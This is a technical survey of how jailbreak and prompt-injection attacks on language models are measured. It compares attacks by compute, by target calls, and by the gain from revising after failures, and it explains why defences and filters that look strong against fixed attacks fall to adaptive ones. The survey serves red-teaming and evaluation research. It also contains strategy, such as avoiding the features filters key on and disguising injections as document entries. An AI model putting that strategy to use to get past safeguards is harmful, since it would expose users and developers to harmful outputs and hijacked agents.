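Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the three attacks on open models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using the 200 HarmBench goals and the 100 JailbreakBench goals. They repeated every combination with ten random seeds. They used a tenth model only to test whether GCG's results carry over from one model to another. The table gives compute to 50% risk on HarmBench for the other nine, in TFLOPs per goal. "Not reached" means that the attack succeeded on fewer than half the goals within ten steps.

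| Target | Gradient search | Iterative refinement | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 | 16 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 174 | 34 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 400 | 39 | 23 |
| Tulu 3 8B, before safety training | 59 | 11 | 9 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning | not reached | not reached | 52 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after preference training | 521 | 80 | 41 |
| Tulu 3 8B, after reinforcement learning | 504 | 72 | 26 |
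| Qwen3-4B | not reached | 31 | 21 |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189 | 45 | 25 |

On Qwen2.5-7B, breaking half the goals takes about 400 TFLOPs per goal with gradient search, 39 with iterative refinement and 23 with templates. After ten steps, their success rates are 73%, 97% and 94% respectively. Refinement succeeds slightly more often than templates but needs 1.7 times as much compute to break half the goals. Gradient search has the lowest success rate and needs 17 times as much compute as templates.

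All three attacks need little compute. A GCG run over 200 goals took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor, or one to three minutes per goal, and the other two attacks took under 20 seconds per goal. Raising the compute an attack needs may deter attackers, as Ehghaghi and colleagues argue, but the amounts they measured would deter hardly anyone.

Gradient search takes twenty times as much compute against the 7B version of Qwen2.5 as against the 0.5B version. Most of this increase occurs because the larger model has fifteen times as many parameters and so takes about fifteen times as much compute to run. Ehghaghi and colleagues take the increase as a sign that larger models resist the attack better, but the drop in GCG's success rate after ten steps, from 99% to 73%, is better evidence of resistance.

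For templates, the judge's compute distorts the comparison in the other direction. Generating ten answers with the 0.5B model would take about 3 TFLOPs, so the judge must account for most of the 8 TFLOPs in the table. The judge uses about the same compute whatever the target, which helps explain why the total for templates rises only by a factor of 2.8 from the smallest model to the largest. A real attacker could read the answers instead of running a judge. The judge's exact share is unclear. The paper reports average judge inputs of about 2,000 tokens, but reading one input of that length would take its 8-billion-parameter judge 32 TFLOPs. That is more than the total for the whole template attack on Qwen2.5-7B, so the published totals must be based on shorter inputs.

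The four Tulu 3 models are successive versions of one 8-billion-parameter model, so differences in size do not affect the comparison. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, raised the template cost from 9 to 52 TFLOPs. Preference training, which teaches the model to favour the better of two answers, lowered it to 41, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers lowered it to 26. Over the same stages, the success rate of templates after ten steps fell from 100% to 50%, then rose to 67% and 90%. The final version is still harder to break than the one before fine-tuning, but it has lost most of the protection gained in the first stage. The order was the same on JailbreakBench, though it shares some goals with HarmBench. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data covered too few attacks and that rewarding correct answers weakened the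 model's tendency to refuse, but they did not test this explanation.

Further training can also protect a model against one attack while exposing it to another. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B that its developers trained to resist harmful requests written in ordinary language. This training raised the cost of refinement and template attacks, but gradient search broke 67% of the goals in ten steps, up from 36%. The protection also varied by subject, with the cost of template attacks differing by a factor of about five between cybercrime and harassment.

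### Why compute rankings disagree

In *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran compared four families of attack on a FLOPs axis. These were optimisation of the input, refinement by a language model, selection among random samples, and genetic search, which combines and mutates promising prompts. They fitted each curve with a saturating exponential, whose simplest form is

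success = a × (1 − e^(−C/k)),

where C is compute, a is the ceiling and k the amount of compute that brings the attack to about 63% of it. The power laws fitted to Best-of-N attacks keep creeping upwards, whereas a curve of this kind flattens out soon after a few multiples of k. A tester can then ask separately how far an attack gets and how quickly.

Attacks that rewrite prompts in ordinary language tended to use compute more efficiently than attacks based on optimisation. To find out why, Wang and colleagues started both kinds of attack from the same state, compared their next updates, and found that rewriting made more progress. They also found that misinformation was typically easier to elicit than other kinds of harm, so the choice of goals affects the fitted curve too.

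An earlier comparison, *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025), reached the opposite ranking. It adapted five attacks to get past a filter that rejects text with very unusual word pairs, tested them on 300 HarmBench goals and counted each attack's total FLOPs. Averaged over ten open models, a random search for effective tokens inside a ready-made template succeeded on 82% of goals, GCG on 24% and PAIR on 13%.

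These studies differed in their budgets as well as their models and judges. Without the filter, the random search used a median of about 34,000 TFLOPs on Llama-2-7B, about 85 times what GCG needed to break half the goals on Qwen2.5-7B. GCG often runs for hundreds of steps, so a curve that ends at ten steps covers only the start of such a run. An attack that looks ineffective at 500 TFLOPs may be the best choice at 50,000, so "not reached" in the table does not mean the model is safe.

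Boreiko and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B behind their word-pair filter and then behind one that uses the model itself to detect unnatural text. The success rate was 62% both times, but the median compute used rose from 52,000 to 234,000 TFLOPs. By the standard of Ehghaghi and colleagues, the second filter is better because a jailbreak takes 4.5 times as much compute. Boreiko and colleagues call this a false sense of security, since an evaluator with a fixed compute limit might run out before finding a jailbreak. Both can be right, because the extra compute deters some attackers but also makes a low measured success rate less trustworthy.

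### A shared budget of target calls

He et al. object to FLOPs partly because N in the formula has to be guessed for closed commercial models. A single total also counts computation on private hardware the same as queries to a provider who can close the account, though an attacker may value the two very differently. In a transfer test that illustrates the difference, Ehghaghi et al. optimised GCG strings on one open model and sent them to Qwen3-8B. The strings succeeded on 15% of HarmBench goals and 6% of JailbreakBench goals, and more optimisation soon stopped helping. These success rates are low, but the target's provider cannot see any of the compute-heavy search.

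Their alternative, Fair-ASR, gives every attack the same number of calls to the target for each goal. The counting rules matter because an attack's calls are easy to miss. Each separately generated response from the target counts as one call, even if several arrive in a batch. Refusals, blocked responses, and calls made during warm-up or exploration also count. Calls to the attacker's own model are listed in a separate column.

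He et al. re-ran eleven attacks under these rules, with up to 100 calls per goal. Three use a short fixed list of templates, one is Best-of-N with random text changes, and seven use a language model as the attacker. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on JailbreakBench, averaged over five target models, for five of the eight attacks that can use a large budget.

| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
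|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM (rewrites the request and embeds it in a scenario) | 40% | 84% | 92% | 98% | 99% |
| TAP (branching refinement) | 16% | 36% | 45% | 60% | 72% |
| Best-of-N | 9% | 27% | 38% | 60% | 79% |
| PAIR (refinement) | 1% | 30% | 37% | 43% | 54% |
| Rainbow Teaming (builds a varied archive of prompts) | 2% | 24% | 33% | 55% | 77% |

ReNeLLM led at every budget, but the order of the other attacks changed as the budget grew. PAIR was last of the eight at one call, third at five and sixth at a hundred. Best-of-N, which doesn't use failed attempts to guide later ones, matched TAP at 30 calls and then passed it. Some gaps, such as 79% against 77%, are too small to settle a ranking, and He and colleagues caution against reading much into them, but PAIR's fall and Best-of-N's rise are much larger.

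One template from the CodeAttack set broke 62% of HarmBench goals on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the first call, and the full set of eight broke an average of 91% across the five targets.

How attacks rank depends on the target as well as the budget. With 20 calls per goal and a different judge, Best-of-N averaged a 7% success rate against GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, while TAP and ReNeLLM each reached about 35%. A new attack by He and colleagues, which combines a single rewrite with random changes and a template, averaged 70%. All three models date from 2025 or early 2026, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

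The number of target calls doesn't measure all of an attacker's work. To break 60% of the JailbreakBench goals on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ReNeLLM needed a budget of one target call but averaged 17 calls to its attacker model, because it checks and rewrites each prompt before sending it. PAIR needed 13 target calls and 7 attacker calls. An attacker who fears a ban should prefer ReNeLLM, while one who pays by the token for the attacker model might prefer PAIR. Call counts also don't reflect how capable the attacker model is. When He and colleagues replaced one 7-billion-parameter attacker model with another, the AutoDAN attack's average ASR on HarmBench rose from 28% to 49% under the same target budget.

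Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, try to put the risk of detection into the success rate itself. A failure scores 0. A success that needed K extra calls, out of a maximum of N, scores

1 − 0.2 × (K/N)².

GCG ran for 250 steps, PAIR for 20 and a template-like attack once, on 100 goals and three open models. The discount lowered GCG's scores by 7 to 9 percentage points and PAIR's by 3 to 12. PAIR's scores fell by exactly a fifth on every model (from 60% to 48%, for example), as they would if every success were counted as using the whole budget.

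The discount is reasonable because every call gives a monitoring system another chance to notice the attack, but the formula reflects this risk poorly. The penalty can never exceed a fifth, and because N is each attack's own maximum, 125 steps of GCG receive the same penalty as 10 of PAIR. If each call carried a 1% chance of a ban, an attacker would survive 20 calls 82% of the time and 250 calls 8% of the time. Moreover, GCG's search runs on the attacker's own copy of the weights, where no provider can detect it. Reporting the number of calls next to the ordinary success rate would let readers apply whatever chance of detection they think realistic.

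### Development cost and use cost

Neither FLOPs nor target calls count the work that goes into an attack before the test begins. People spent time inventing the eight disguises in JailBroken and the templates in CodeAttack, but neither the 23 TFLOPs nor the single target call includes that time. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out the work of writing templates. A look-up table of ready-made jailbreaks would be the extreme case, because finding an entry takes almost no arithmetic.

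Let D be the cost of developing an attack, c the cost of using it on one goal, and n the number of goals the attacker uses it on. The cost per goal is

D/n + c.

Suppose an expert takes 40 hours to devise a template that then needs one minute per goal, while a rival method needs no preparation but takes 30 minutes per goal. On a benchmark of 200 goals, the template takes 12 + 1 = 13 minutes per goal, so it is faster. A tester who left out the preparation time, D, would report 1 minute against 30, which makes the template's advantage look much larger than it is. For an attacker with a single goal, the template takes just over 40 hours and the rival takes half an hour. The two methods take the same total time at about 83 goals.

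Automated attacks also take resources to develop. The attack in *Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) used 1,145 attempts to build a memory of useful techniques. These made up 53.7% of all its attempts after 50 goals, but 16.8% after 400. Even copying a published method takes work. In *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), AI agents used an average of 3.86 million tokens to turn one paper into a working attack, though most of these were cached text that the agents had already processed.

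Whether to include D depends on whether the attacker would have to pay it. Someone who downloads a published template pays almost nothing, so a developer whose model is still vulnerable to that template should treat the attack as nearly free. Once the developer has blocked every published template, the next attacker has to find a new one, and D becomes the main cost. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates this cost directly, as the dollar price of searching for a jailbreak that works on at least 75% of requests in a given subject.

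The developer also has some control over n. If the developer notices the template in the example and retrains the model to block it after 20 goals, the time per goal rises from 13 minutes to about two hours, and the attacker would have done better with the method that needed no preparation.

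## How much does revising the attack add at equal budget?

Best-of-N overtook PAIR and TAP at large budgets in the comparison by He and colleagues, but these attacks differ in more than whether they use failed attempts to revise later ones. The adaptation gain isolates the effect of revision. It is the adaptive attack's ASR minus that of its budget-matched control at a given budget.

A companion measure, the query ratio, compares budgets at the same success rate. If N(a) is the smallest budget at which an attack reaches an ASR of a, then

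query ratio = N(a) for the control / N(a) for the adaptive attack.

A gain of 20 points means an attacker achieves another fifth of the goals by revising. A ratio of 5 means an attacker who doesn't revise needs five times as many attempts to do as well.

### The chance of success at each attempt

For a single goal, let h₁ be the chance that the first attempt succeeds, h₂ the chance that the second succeeds if the first failed, and so on. The chance of at least one success in N attempts is

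1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_N).

A fixed attack has the same chance of success on every attempt, so the formula for independent attempts applies. Revising the attack can change that chance from one attempt to the next. Suppose a fixed attack always has a 1% chance, while an adaptive one starts at 1%, rises evenly to 5% at the fiftieth attempt and stays there.

| Attempts | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack | Adaptation gain | Query ratio |
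|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 13% | 3 points | 1.4 |
| 50 | 39% | 78% | 39 points | 3.0 |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% | 5 points | 4.8 |

The gain from revising the attack is small at ten attempts, because the attacker has learned little, and small again at 300, because the control does almost as well by then. The query ratio keeps growing from ten attempts to 300. Reporting only the gain at 300 attempts would make revision look nearly worthless, although the control would need more than 1,400 attempts to match the adaptive attack's result at 300.

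Revising can also lower each attempt's chance of success, for instance if the attacker keeps refining an idea that won't work. If that chance fell evenly from 1% to 0.2% over 50 attempts, the attacker would have a 26% chance of succeeding at least once and would have done better to ignore every response.

How much revising an attack raises its chance of success depends on how much the attacker learns from each failure. Wallace and colleagues show GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker model, finding a secret four-digit PIN by narrowing the range with each query. Fourteen yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of 10,000 numbers, whereas fourteen random guesses would find it about 0.14% of the time. Most attacks on language models gain much less from each response, because a bare refusal gives a jailbreaker far less information.

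When an attack is run on a list of goals, its success rate per attempt falls even if the attack never changes, because the easy goals drop out first. Under the Beta mixture that Feng and colleagues used in their simulations, a fixed attack's next attempt at a still-unbroken goal succeeds 9% of the time at the start, 3% after ten failures and 0.4% after a hundred. An adaptive attacker may therefore still be learning even if its success rate falls, and it would be learning a great deal if its rate held steady on the remaining goals.

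### What the control has to match

Giving two attackers the same number of attempts doesn't isolate the effect of revision if their first attacks differ. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SIR*, attacked AI agents that operate a computer through its screen, by planting instructions in forum posts that the agents would read. Their attacker used feedback from its failed attempts and made up to ten attempts per case. Against Gemini 3.5 Flash, it succeeded in 28% of 50 cases, while the benchmark's own hand-written injection never succeeded. But even the attacker's first attempt used a new injection written for each case, so the 28-point gap combines the effect of feedback with that of a better starting attack.

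Attacker compute is harder to equalise than the number of target calls. If each attempt adds 1,000 tokens to the record, an attacker that rereads all its earlier attempts before making a new one will have read about 1.2 million tokens of them by its fiftieth attempt. An attacker that starts afresh each time reads only its instructions. Caching reduces this difference in compute but doesn't remove it.

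Both attackers should have access to the same feedback, even though only one of them revises. If the adaptive attacker sees a judge's scores, the control should be able to use those scores to pick its best attempt. Both should also have the same stopping rule, because an adaptive attack that succeeds only if its final prompt works is at a disadvantage against a control that succeeds if any of a hundred attempts works. Both need the same judge, preferably one whose scores didn't guide the revisions.

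Differences in budget alone can change how published attacks rank. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) re-ran five attacks that spread a request over several turns of conversation, using 159 HarmBench goals. With the original papers' settings and up to 50 messages to the target, X-Teaming succeeded on 88% of the goals against GPT-4o, and Crescendo, a simpler attack, succeeded on 74%. X-Teaming can abandon a conversation and start again with a new plan. With only ten messages and no restarts, it fell to 72%, while Crescendo scored 79%. Much of X-Teaming's original lead came from its larger search budget.

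Zhang and colleagues then swapped the parts of these attacks one at a time. The prompt-writing method made the most difference, while rewriting failed prompts and deciding when to retry or restart brought moderate gains. The two strongest prompt-writing methods, from Crescendo and X-Teaming, base each message on the conversation so far. This suggests that reacting to the target during a conversation may help more than repairing a message after it fails, though these two methods also differ from the rest in other ways. Across repeated runs, random variation on Crescendo's single plan eventually did about as well as working through X-Teaming's list of different plans.

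### The same attacker in sequence and in parallel

In one test in OpenAI's July 2026 report on GPT-Red, Wallace and colleagues kept the attacker's weights fixed. The attacker was an internal "helpful-only" model, one without the usual training to refuse. The target, a GPT-5-series model, had a rule in a high-priority message, such as never to reveal a PIN. The attacker wrote text for a lower-priority message to try to make the target break the rule. It made N attempts, either independently or in sequence with the results of earlier attempts in view.

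Success rose with the number of calls in both cases. The sequential attacker succeeded more often for the same number of calls, and its lead widened as the calls increased. The first two rows of the worked example show the same pattern, where the chance of success is climbing and the control is still far from its ceiling. Since both attackers were the same model, the lead must come from what the sequential attacker learned within each run.

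An outside attacker might gain less from revising, because the sequential attacker used the same kind of query tool as GPT-Red, which gives unusually rich feedback. A program can also check rules of this kind, which gives clearer feedback than a debatable judgement about harm. Wallace and colleagues describe the two methods as using equal compute, but they plot success against calls to the target, which leaves out the compute the sequential attacker uses to read its growing record.

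In another comparison from the same paper, on scenarios from a 2025 public prompt injection competition, GPT-5.5 roughly matched human red-teamers when it wrote a single attack without querying the target, and did much better once it could query. That improvement combines the effects of revision and extra tries, which is why measuring revision alone requires a comparison at equal budget.

### An attacker that changes during the attack

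In *Red-TTT*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) update the attacker model's weights during the attack, so it isn't limited to what it can infer from a written record. For each of 200 HarmBench goals, the attacker makes 120 attempts in 15 batches of eight. They update its weights after each batch and reset them before the next goal. The control starts from the same attacker and makes 120 attempts per goal without updates.

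Hu and colleagues tested three starting attackers, all based on the same 7-billion-parameter model. One was just asked for an adversarial prompt, one used ReNeLLM's rewriting and scenarios, and one had already been trained to write jailbreaks. The table gives the ASR on each target, averaged over the three attackers.

| Target | One attempt | PAIR | TAP | Best-of-120 | Updated attacker | Adaptation gain |
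|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 8.5% | 63.5% | 76.3% | 12.8 points |
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.3% | 9.7% | 5.2% | 42.8% | 63.2% | 20.3 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.8% | 14.0% | 24.5% | 70.2% | 86.3% | 16.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.3% | 18.3% | 20.7% | 47.2% | 63.7% | 16.5 points |

Across the four targets, the updated attacker averaged 72.4% and Best-of-120 averaged 55.9%. The gain was positive in all twelve combinations of attacker and target, ranging from 9 to 23 points. The smallest gains, 9 points, came where ReNeLLM's control had already reached 77% and 86%, which left little room for improvement. This comparison does not address how large a gain must be to stand out from chance.

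Even so, most of the gain came from repetition. Going from one attempt to 120 without any learning raised the average ASR by about 47 points, and learning added another 16 or 17.

For the simplest attacker against Llama-3-8B, Hu and colleagues found that the control needed about 17 times as many attempts, roughly 2,000 per goal, to reach the updated attacker's 66% success rate. They warn against applying this ratio to other attackers or targets. The ratio is large partly because Best-of-N's success rate rises so slowly at that point. If every goal had the same 1% chance of success per attempt, the same rise from 49% to 66% would take only 1.6 times as many attempts.

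In one case study, the chance of success rose within a run. The control failed in all 120 attempts at the goal. The updated attacker had no successes in its first four batches, then one, two, four and four in the next four batches of eight. In this case and another, the attacker model at first refused to write an attack, and in the second case it kept refusing for several batches. Some of the measured gain therefore comes from overcoming the attacker's own safety training, which would have been unnecessary with a better choice of starting attacker. This can't explain all of the gain, because the attacker already trained for jailbreaking still gained 12.5 to 23 points.

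The two attackers also don't make quite the same number of calls to the target. Hu and colleagues have the target model rate each of its own responses, so the updated attacker calls it about 240 times per goal. Under the counting rules of He and colleagues, the control would get 240 attempts, and the query ratio of 17 would fall to about 8.5. The adaptation gain would shrink less. On Llama-3-8B, the control gained 17 points over about four doublings of its budget, so one extra doubling would add around 4 points, or somewhat more if the early doublings help most. A real attacker could avoid the rating calls by using another model to rate the responses.

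The choice of judge matters more. The score that guides the updates includes the confidence of HarmBench's classifier, which also helps decide the final ASR, so the attacker may partly be learning what that classifier accepts. To check this, Hu and colleagues had a different judge, Gemini 3 Flash, re-score the responses obtained with the simplest attacker. Averaged over the four targets, the updated attacker succeeded 57% of the time and the control 38% under the original judging, 35% and 25% under the new judge with the same instructions, and 25.5% and 18% with stricter instructions. The gain fell from 19 points to 9 and then to 7.5, but it stayed positive on every target. Hu and colleagues write that the effect does not shrink under stricter judging, which is roughly true only of the ratio between the two success rates.

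Updating an attacker doesn't always help, either. Hu and colleagues changed one setting at a time for the simplest attacker on Llama-3-8B. The standard version scored 66%, and the control, which doesn't learn, scored 49%. The eight altered versions scored between 46% and 56%. One that split the 120 attempts into three large batches instead of fifteen small ones scored 46%, below the control. An attacker facing a new target would not know in advance which settings work, and the budget of 120 doesn't include the attempts needed to find out.

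### Why PAIR and TAP fell so far behind

PAIR and TAP also learn from failed attempts, yet their success rates in Hu and colleagues' table average about 14% and 15%, against 56% for Best-of-120. Useless feedback alone can't explain this gap, because an attacker that ignored its feedback would in effect be making independent attempts and should score close to Best-of-120. In five of the 24 comparisons, PAIR or TAP with 120 attempts did worse than a single attempt by the starting attacker.

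Something must therefore have made these runs worse than plain repetition. Successive revisions of one prompt resemble each other, so they tend to fail together if the underlying idea is bad. An attacker that starts afresh each time tries more ideas. The judging may also have contributed, because a separate judge scores the responses while PAIR is running. If that judge mistakes a failure for a success, the run can end with a prompt that the final judge rejects. The attacker model's instructions also differ from the control's, so even the first attempt isn't the same.

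Other results suggest that much of the gap comes from the set-up. In He and colleagues' comparison, the three attacks finished in the same order at 100 calls per goal, but the differences were much smaller. *Jailbreak Foundry* reports high success for PAIR when it is configured as in the original paper, though the attack used many tokens. The attacker model can evidently refine a prompt, since Ehghaghi and colleagues used the same one in their successful PAIR runs, though against easier targets and with a different judge.

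A more direct test measures whether the revised prompts are better. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) ran five attacks on four open models, using 100 HarmBench goals, and saved the prompt from every step. They then drew many responses to each saved prompt and compared its success rate, at 50 responses per prompt, with that of the first prompt in the run. This separates the quality of a prompt from the number of tries that went into finding it. Only GCG (the gradient search) and, to a lesser extent, PAIR produced consistently better prompts over the run. The other attacks improved their prompts little in later steps, although one of them, AutoDAN, starts from templates that were already very effective on two of the models.

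Beyer and colleagues suspected that PAIR succeeds mainly because each step gives it another try. Their results support a weaker version of this, since PAIR's revisions improve its prompts only modestly. PAIR's place in Hu and colleagues' table is therefore best read as a small benefit from feedback combined with a poorly suited set-up. The 42-point gap between PAIR and Best-of-120 shouldn't be used to measure how much feedback hurts.

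### Feedback that carries over to the next goal

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the attacker forgets everything between goals. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (October 2026) instead studies an attacker that learns only between goals. The attacker has a fixed library of 30 published attacks and may try five of them on each of the 100 JailbreakBench goals. The attacks never change, so the attacker decides only the order in which to try them.

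The attacker can base that order on three kinds of information. It may know how often each attack succeeded on an earlier set of 50 goals. It may ask a language model which attacks suit the request and the target, an approach the study calls semantic guidance. Or it may use feedback from the goals it has already attempted. The table gives the ASR on GPT-5.2 after one attempt and after five, with no added defence and with Backtranslation, SmoothLLM or LlamaGuard. Backtranslation tries to reconstruct the intent behind a request, SmoothLLM checks for consistency across altered copies of it, and LlamaGuard is a classifier.

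| Information used | No added defence | Backtranslation | SmoothLLM | LlamaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past success rates | 36%, 77% | 12%, 62% | 27%, 51% | 3%, 19% |
| Past rates and semantic guidance | 39%, 79% | 31%, 67% | 27%, 54% | 5%, 28% |
| Past rates and feedback | 43%, 78% | 25%, 62% | 26%, 55% | 5%, 25% |
| All three | 44%, 80% | 39%, 67% | 28%, 55% | 14%, 35% |

Without an added defence, feedback raises the ASR at one attempt from 36% to 43% but hardly changes it at five. With five attempts, the attacker reaches most of the useful attacks even without feedback, so feedback mostly helps it find them sooner. Feedback matters more behind LlamaGuard, where the earlier success rates no longer hold. The attack with the best record drops out of the top ten there, and the one that had ranked seventh becomes the best.

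The study uses Thompson sampling to learn from feedback without semantic guidance. It keeps a Beta distribution for each attack's chance of success. Before each goal, it draws a random value from every distribution and tries the attacks in order from the highest value to the lowest. An attack with a past success rate of p starts with α = 5p + 1 and β = 5(1 − p) + 1, so its past record counts for as much as five new attempts. Each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 1 to β. An attack that used to work 90% of the time starts with an estimate of 79%, which falls to 29% after twelve straight failures.

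The random draws make the attacker sometimes try doubtful attacks, which wastes attempts if the best order is already known. On Gemma-4-26B, where past success rates were a good guide, adding feedback in this way lowered the ASR from 59% to 50% at one attempt and from 90% to 87% at five. On DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the ASR at one attempt fell from 92% to 86%.

Feedback helps most when the attacker knows nothing beforehand. When the researchers withheld the past success rates, trying the attacks on GPT-5.2 in random order broke 5% of the goals in one attempt and 19% in five. Feedback raised these figures to 40% and 64%. Semantic guidance alone gave 20% and 55%, and combining it with feedback gave 32% and 61%, slightly worse than feedback alone. Guidance also used about 12,000 tokens per goal on GPT-5.2, mostly cached text, while the attacks themselves used 2,400 to 3,500.

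These gains require several goals, because the method reorders its attacks only after finishing a goal. An attacker with one goal would gain nothing from it. With a hundred goals, the attacker uses failures on the first few to choose better first attempts on the rest. Results also depend on the sequence of goals. Across five sequences, the ASR at five attempts varied by 2 to 8 points for Thompson sampling, and by at most 2 points when the attacker also had semantic guidance.

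Lessons can carry over to new targets as well as new goals. Xiong and colleagues' attacker turns its failures into short written principles and keeps them in a shared library. On 50 new cases involving a user task it had not seen, success was 8 to 20 points higher with the finished library than with the original one, without further learning. The principles it found while attacking Claude Opus 4.6 also improved its attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. By contrast, when Hu and colleagues sent prompts found for one target to another, their updated attacker's prompts beat the control's by only 0 to 6.5 points.

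### When revision pays

Revising pays if it raises the chance of success by more than the attempts it displaces would have. Suppose an attacker has the resources for B more fresh attempts, each with a small chance p of success, and a revision costs as much as r of those attempts. If the revision would raise the chance to p′ for all later attempts, it pays when

p′/p > B / (B − r).

Beyer and colleagues estimate that one PAIR revision takes as much compute as drawing 35 responses from the target. If an attacker has enough compute left for 50 responses, a revision has to more than triple the chance of success to be worthwhile. With enough for 1,000, an improvement of about 4% is sufficient. Attackers with little compute should therefore mostly draw more responses from the same prompt, while those with a lot can revise first and then draw many responses from the improved prompt. Most published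 attacks follow neither strategy, because they draw a single response per prompt. When Beyer and colleagues moved compute from revising to drawing responses, success rose by up to 37 points for the same number of FLOPs.

The answer changes if the attacker is limited by target queries instead. On Llama 3.1 8B, 50 responses to the plain requests broke 46% of the goals, and 1,000 responses broke 65%. After 250 steps of gradient search on the attacker's own hardware, 50 responses broke 84%. Measured in responses, the adaptation gain is 38 points and the query ratio is above 20. But each search step takes about as much compute as 92 responses, so a control with equal compute would need about 23,000 responses. Nobody ran that control, so these figures don't show whether the search beats repeating the plain requests when only compute is limited.

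The other condition is that the attacker must be able to learn something useful from failures. Kang, Rawls and colleagues (2026), in *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer*, varied the quality of the feedback while keeping the rest of the attack the same. Their targets were AI agents working in simulated business software, and success depended on the final state of the software rather than a judge's opinion of the text. When a separate model read a record of each failure and explained it, the attack succeeded on 57.3% of the tasks. When the target itself explained the failure, within the same session, success rose to 63.2%. The improvement was larger for indirect prompt injections (49.4% to 56.8%) than for direct requests (73.1% to 76.0%), probably because an indirect attack can go wrong in more places.

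Much of the benefit of revision came from the target's private reasoning. Removing it from the session before asking for an explanation lowered the success rate by 6 to 17 percentage points, depending on the model and type of attack. A provider that hides this reasoning therefore makes revision less useful to attackers but doesn't make any single attempt harder.

A good diagnosis also doesn't help if the attacker won't act on it. When Kang and colleagues had the target write the next attack as well as explain the failure, the success rate fell from 63.2% to 46.2%. The share of tasks with a refusal rose from 14% to 48%, and the target still wrote weaker attacks in one set-up where it rarely refused. A fresh session of the same model, given the same kind of diagnosis, had this problem much less.

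## Why do defences look stronger against fixed attacks?

In Hu and colleagues' budget-matched comparisons, revising an attack raised its success rate by 9 to 23 percentage points. Papers on defences often report much larger differences. The developers of the MetaSecAlign defence reported a 2% success rate for a benchmark's standard attack, and an adaptive attack later reached 96%. But the adaptive attack also used a better method and far more attempts.

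A fixed test measures what share of a list of attacks a defence blocks, but a real attacker needs just one input that works on the model and gets past the defence. If developers tune a filter on attacks like those on the list, it can learn to block them all by features they share, such as phrases that sound like commands. It can then miss inputs that have the same effect without those features.

Suppose 30% of an attacker's inputs would work on an undefended model, and a filter blocks 99% of those. Each attempt then has a 0.3% chance of success, and the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts is 26%. An attacker who works out what triggers the filter and avoids it again has a 30% chance per attempt, and a 97% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

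Most prompt injection defences check whether the text an agent has read resembles an injection, and *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to this check. The attacker wrote that text and can change how it looks without changing its aim. A check of whether the agent's next action serves the user's request would be harder to get around, because the attacker doesn't control the request.

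A filter can protect an agent better when the user's request is specific. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a filter called PIGuard on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. The adaptive attack succeeded 17% of the time when the user had spelled out the action and its details, and 54% of the time when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document listed. In the second case, the injection can pass as another entry in the document, so it doesn't have to read like an instruction.

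### Image classifiers, 2017 to 2020

Researchers had already met this problem with image classifiers, which attackers can fool by altering a picture slightly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that in 2017 Carlini and Wagner evaded all ten of the methods they tested for detecting such pictures.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* covers nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Seven of them worked by making the classifier's gradients useless, sometimes unintentionally. Standard attacks follow gradients, so they failed even though images that fool the classifier still existed. Once Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found substitutes for the missing gradients, they broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The other two defences used adversarial training, which trains the model on new attacks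 generated as it learns. One of these kept 47% accuracy under attack, consistent with its developers' claims.

Researchers responded by testing their defences adaptively. The share who did so rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues then circumvented all thirteen recent defences they examined. Many of the original tests had reused an "adaptive" attack built for an earlier defence. The successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the defence papers because they focused on the one or two components that mattered.

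No single strategy broke all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. That conclusion is now more doubtful than the rest of the paper, because a language model can read a description of a defence and propose ways around it. A general-purpose search program can therefore do some of the tailoring that used to require an expert.

### Twelve defences against language-model attacks

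Nasr and colleagues brought this kind of testing to language models in October 2025. They chose twelve published defences, most of which had originally reported an ASR near zero. These were of four types:

- Prompting: Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO add text or markers that remind the model what it should be doing.
- Training: Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
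- Filtering: Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor use a separate detector.
- Secret knowledge: Data Sentinel and MELON run a hidden test that an injection should disturb.

Of the four kinds of attack, the gradient attack was used only against RPO. In the reinforcement-learning attack, an attacker model was given the methods section of the defence's paper and had 32 sessions of five attempts at each case, with its weights updated across sessions. In the search attack, a language model rewrote promising attempts, using up to 800 queries per case. For the human attack, more than 500 people entered a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

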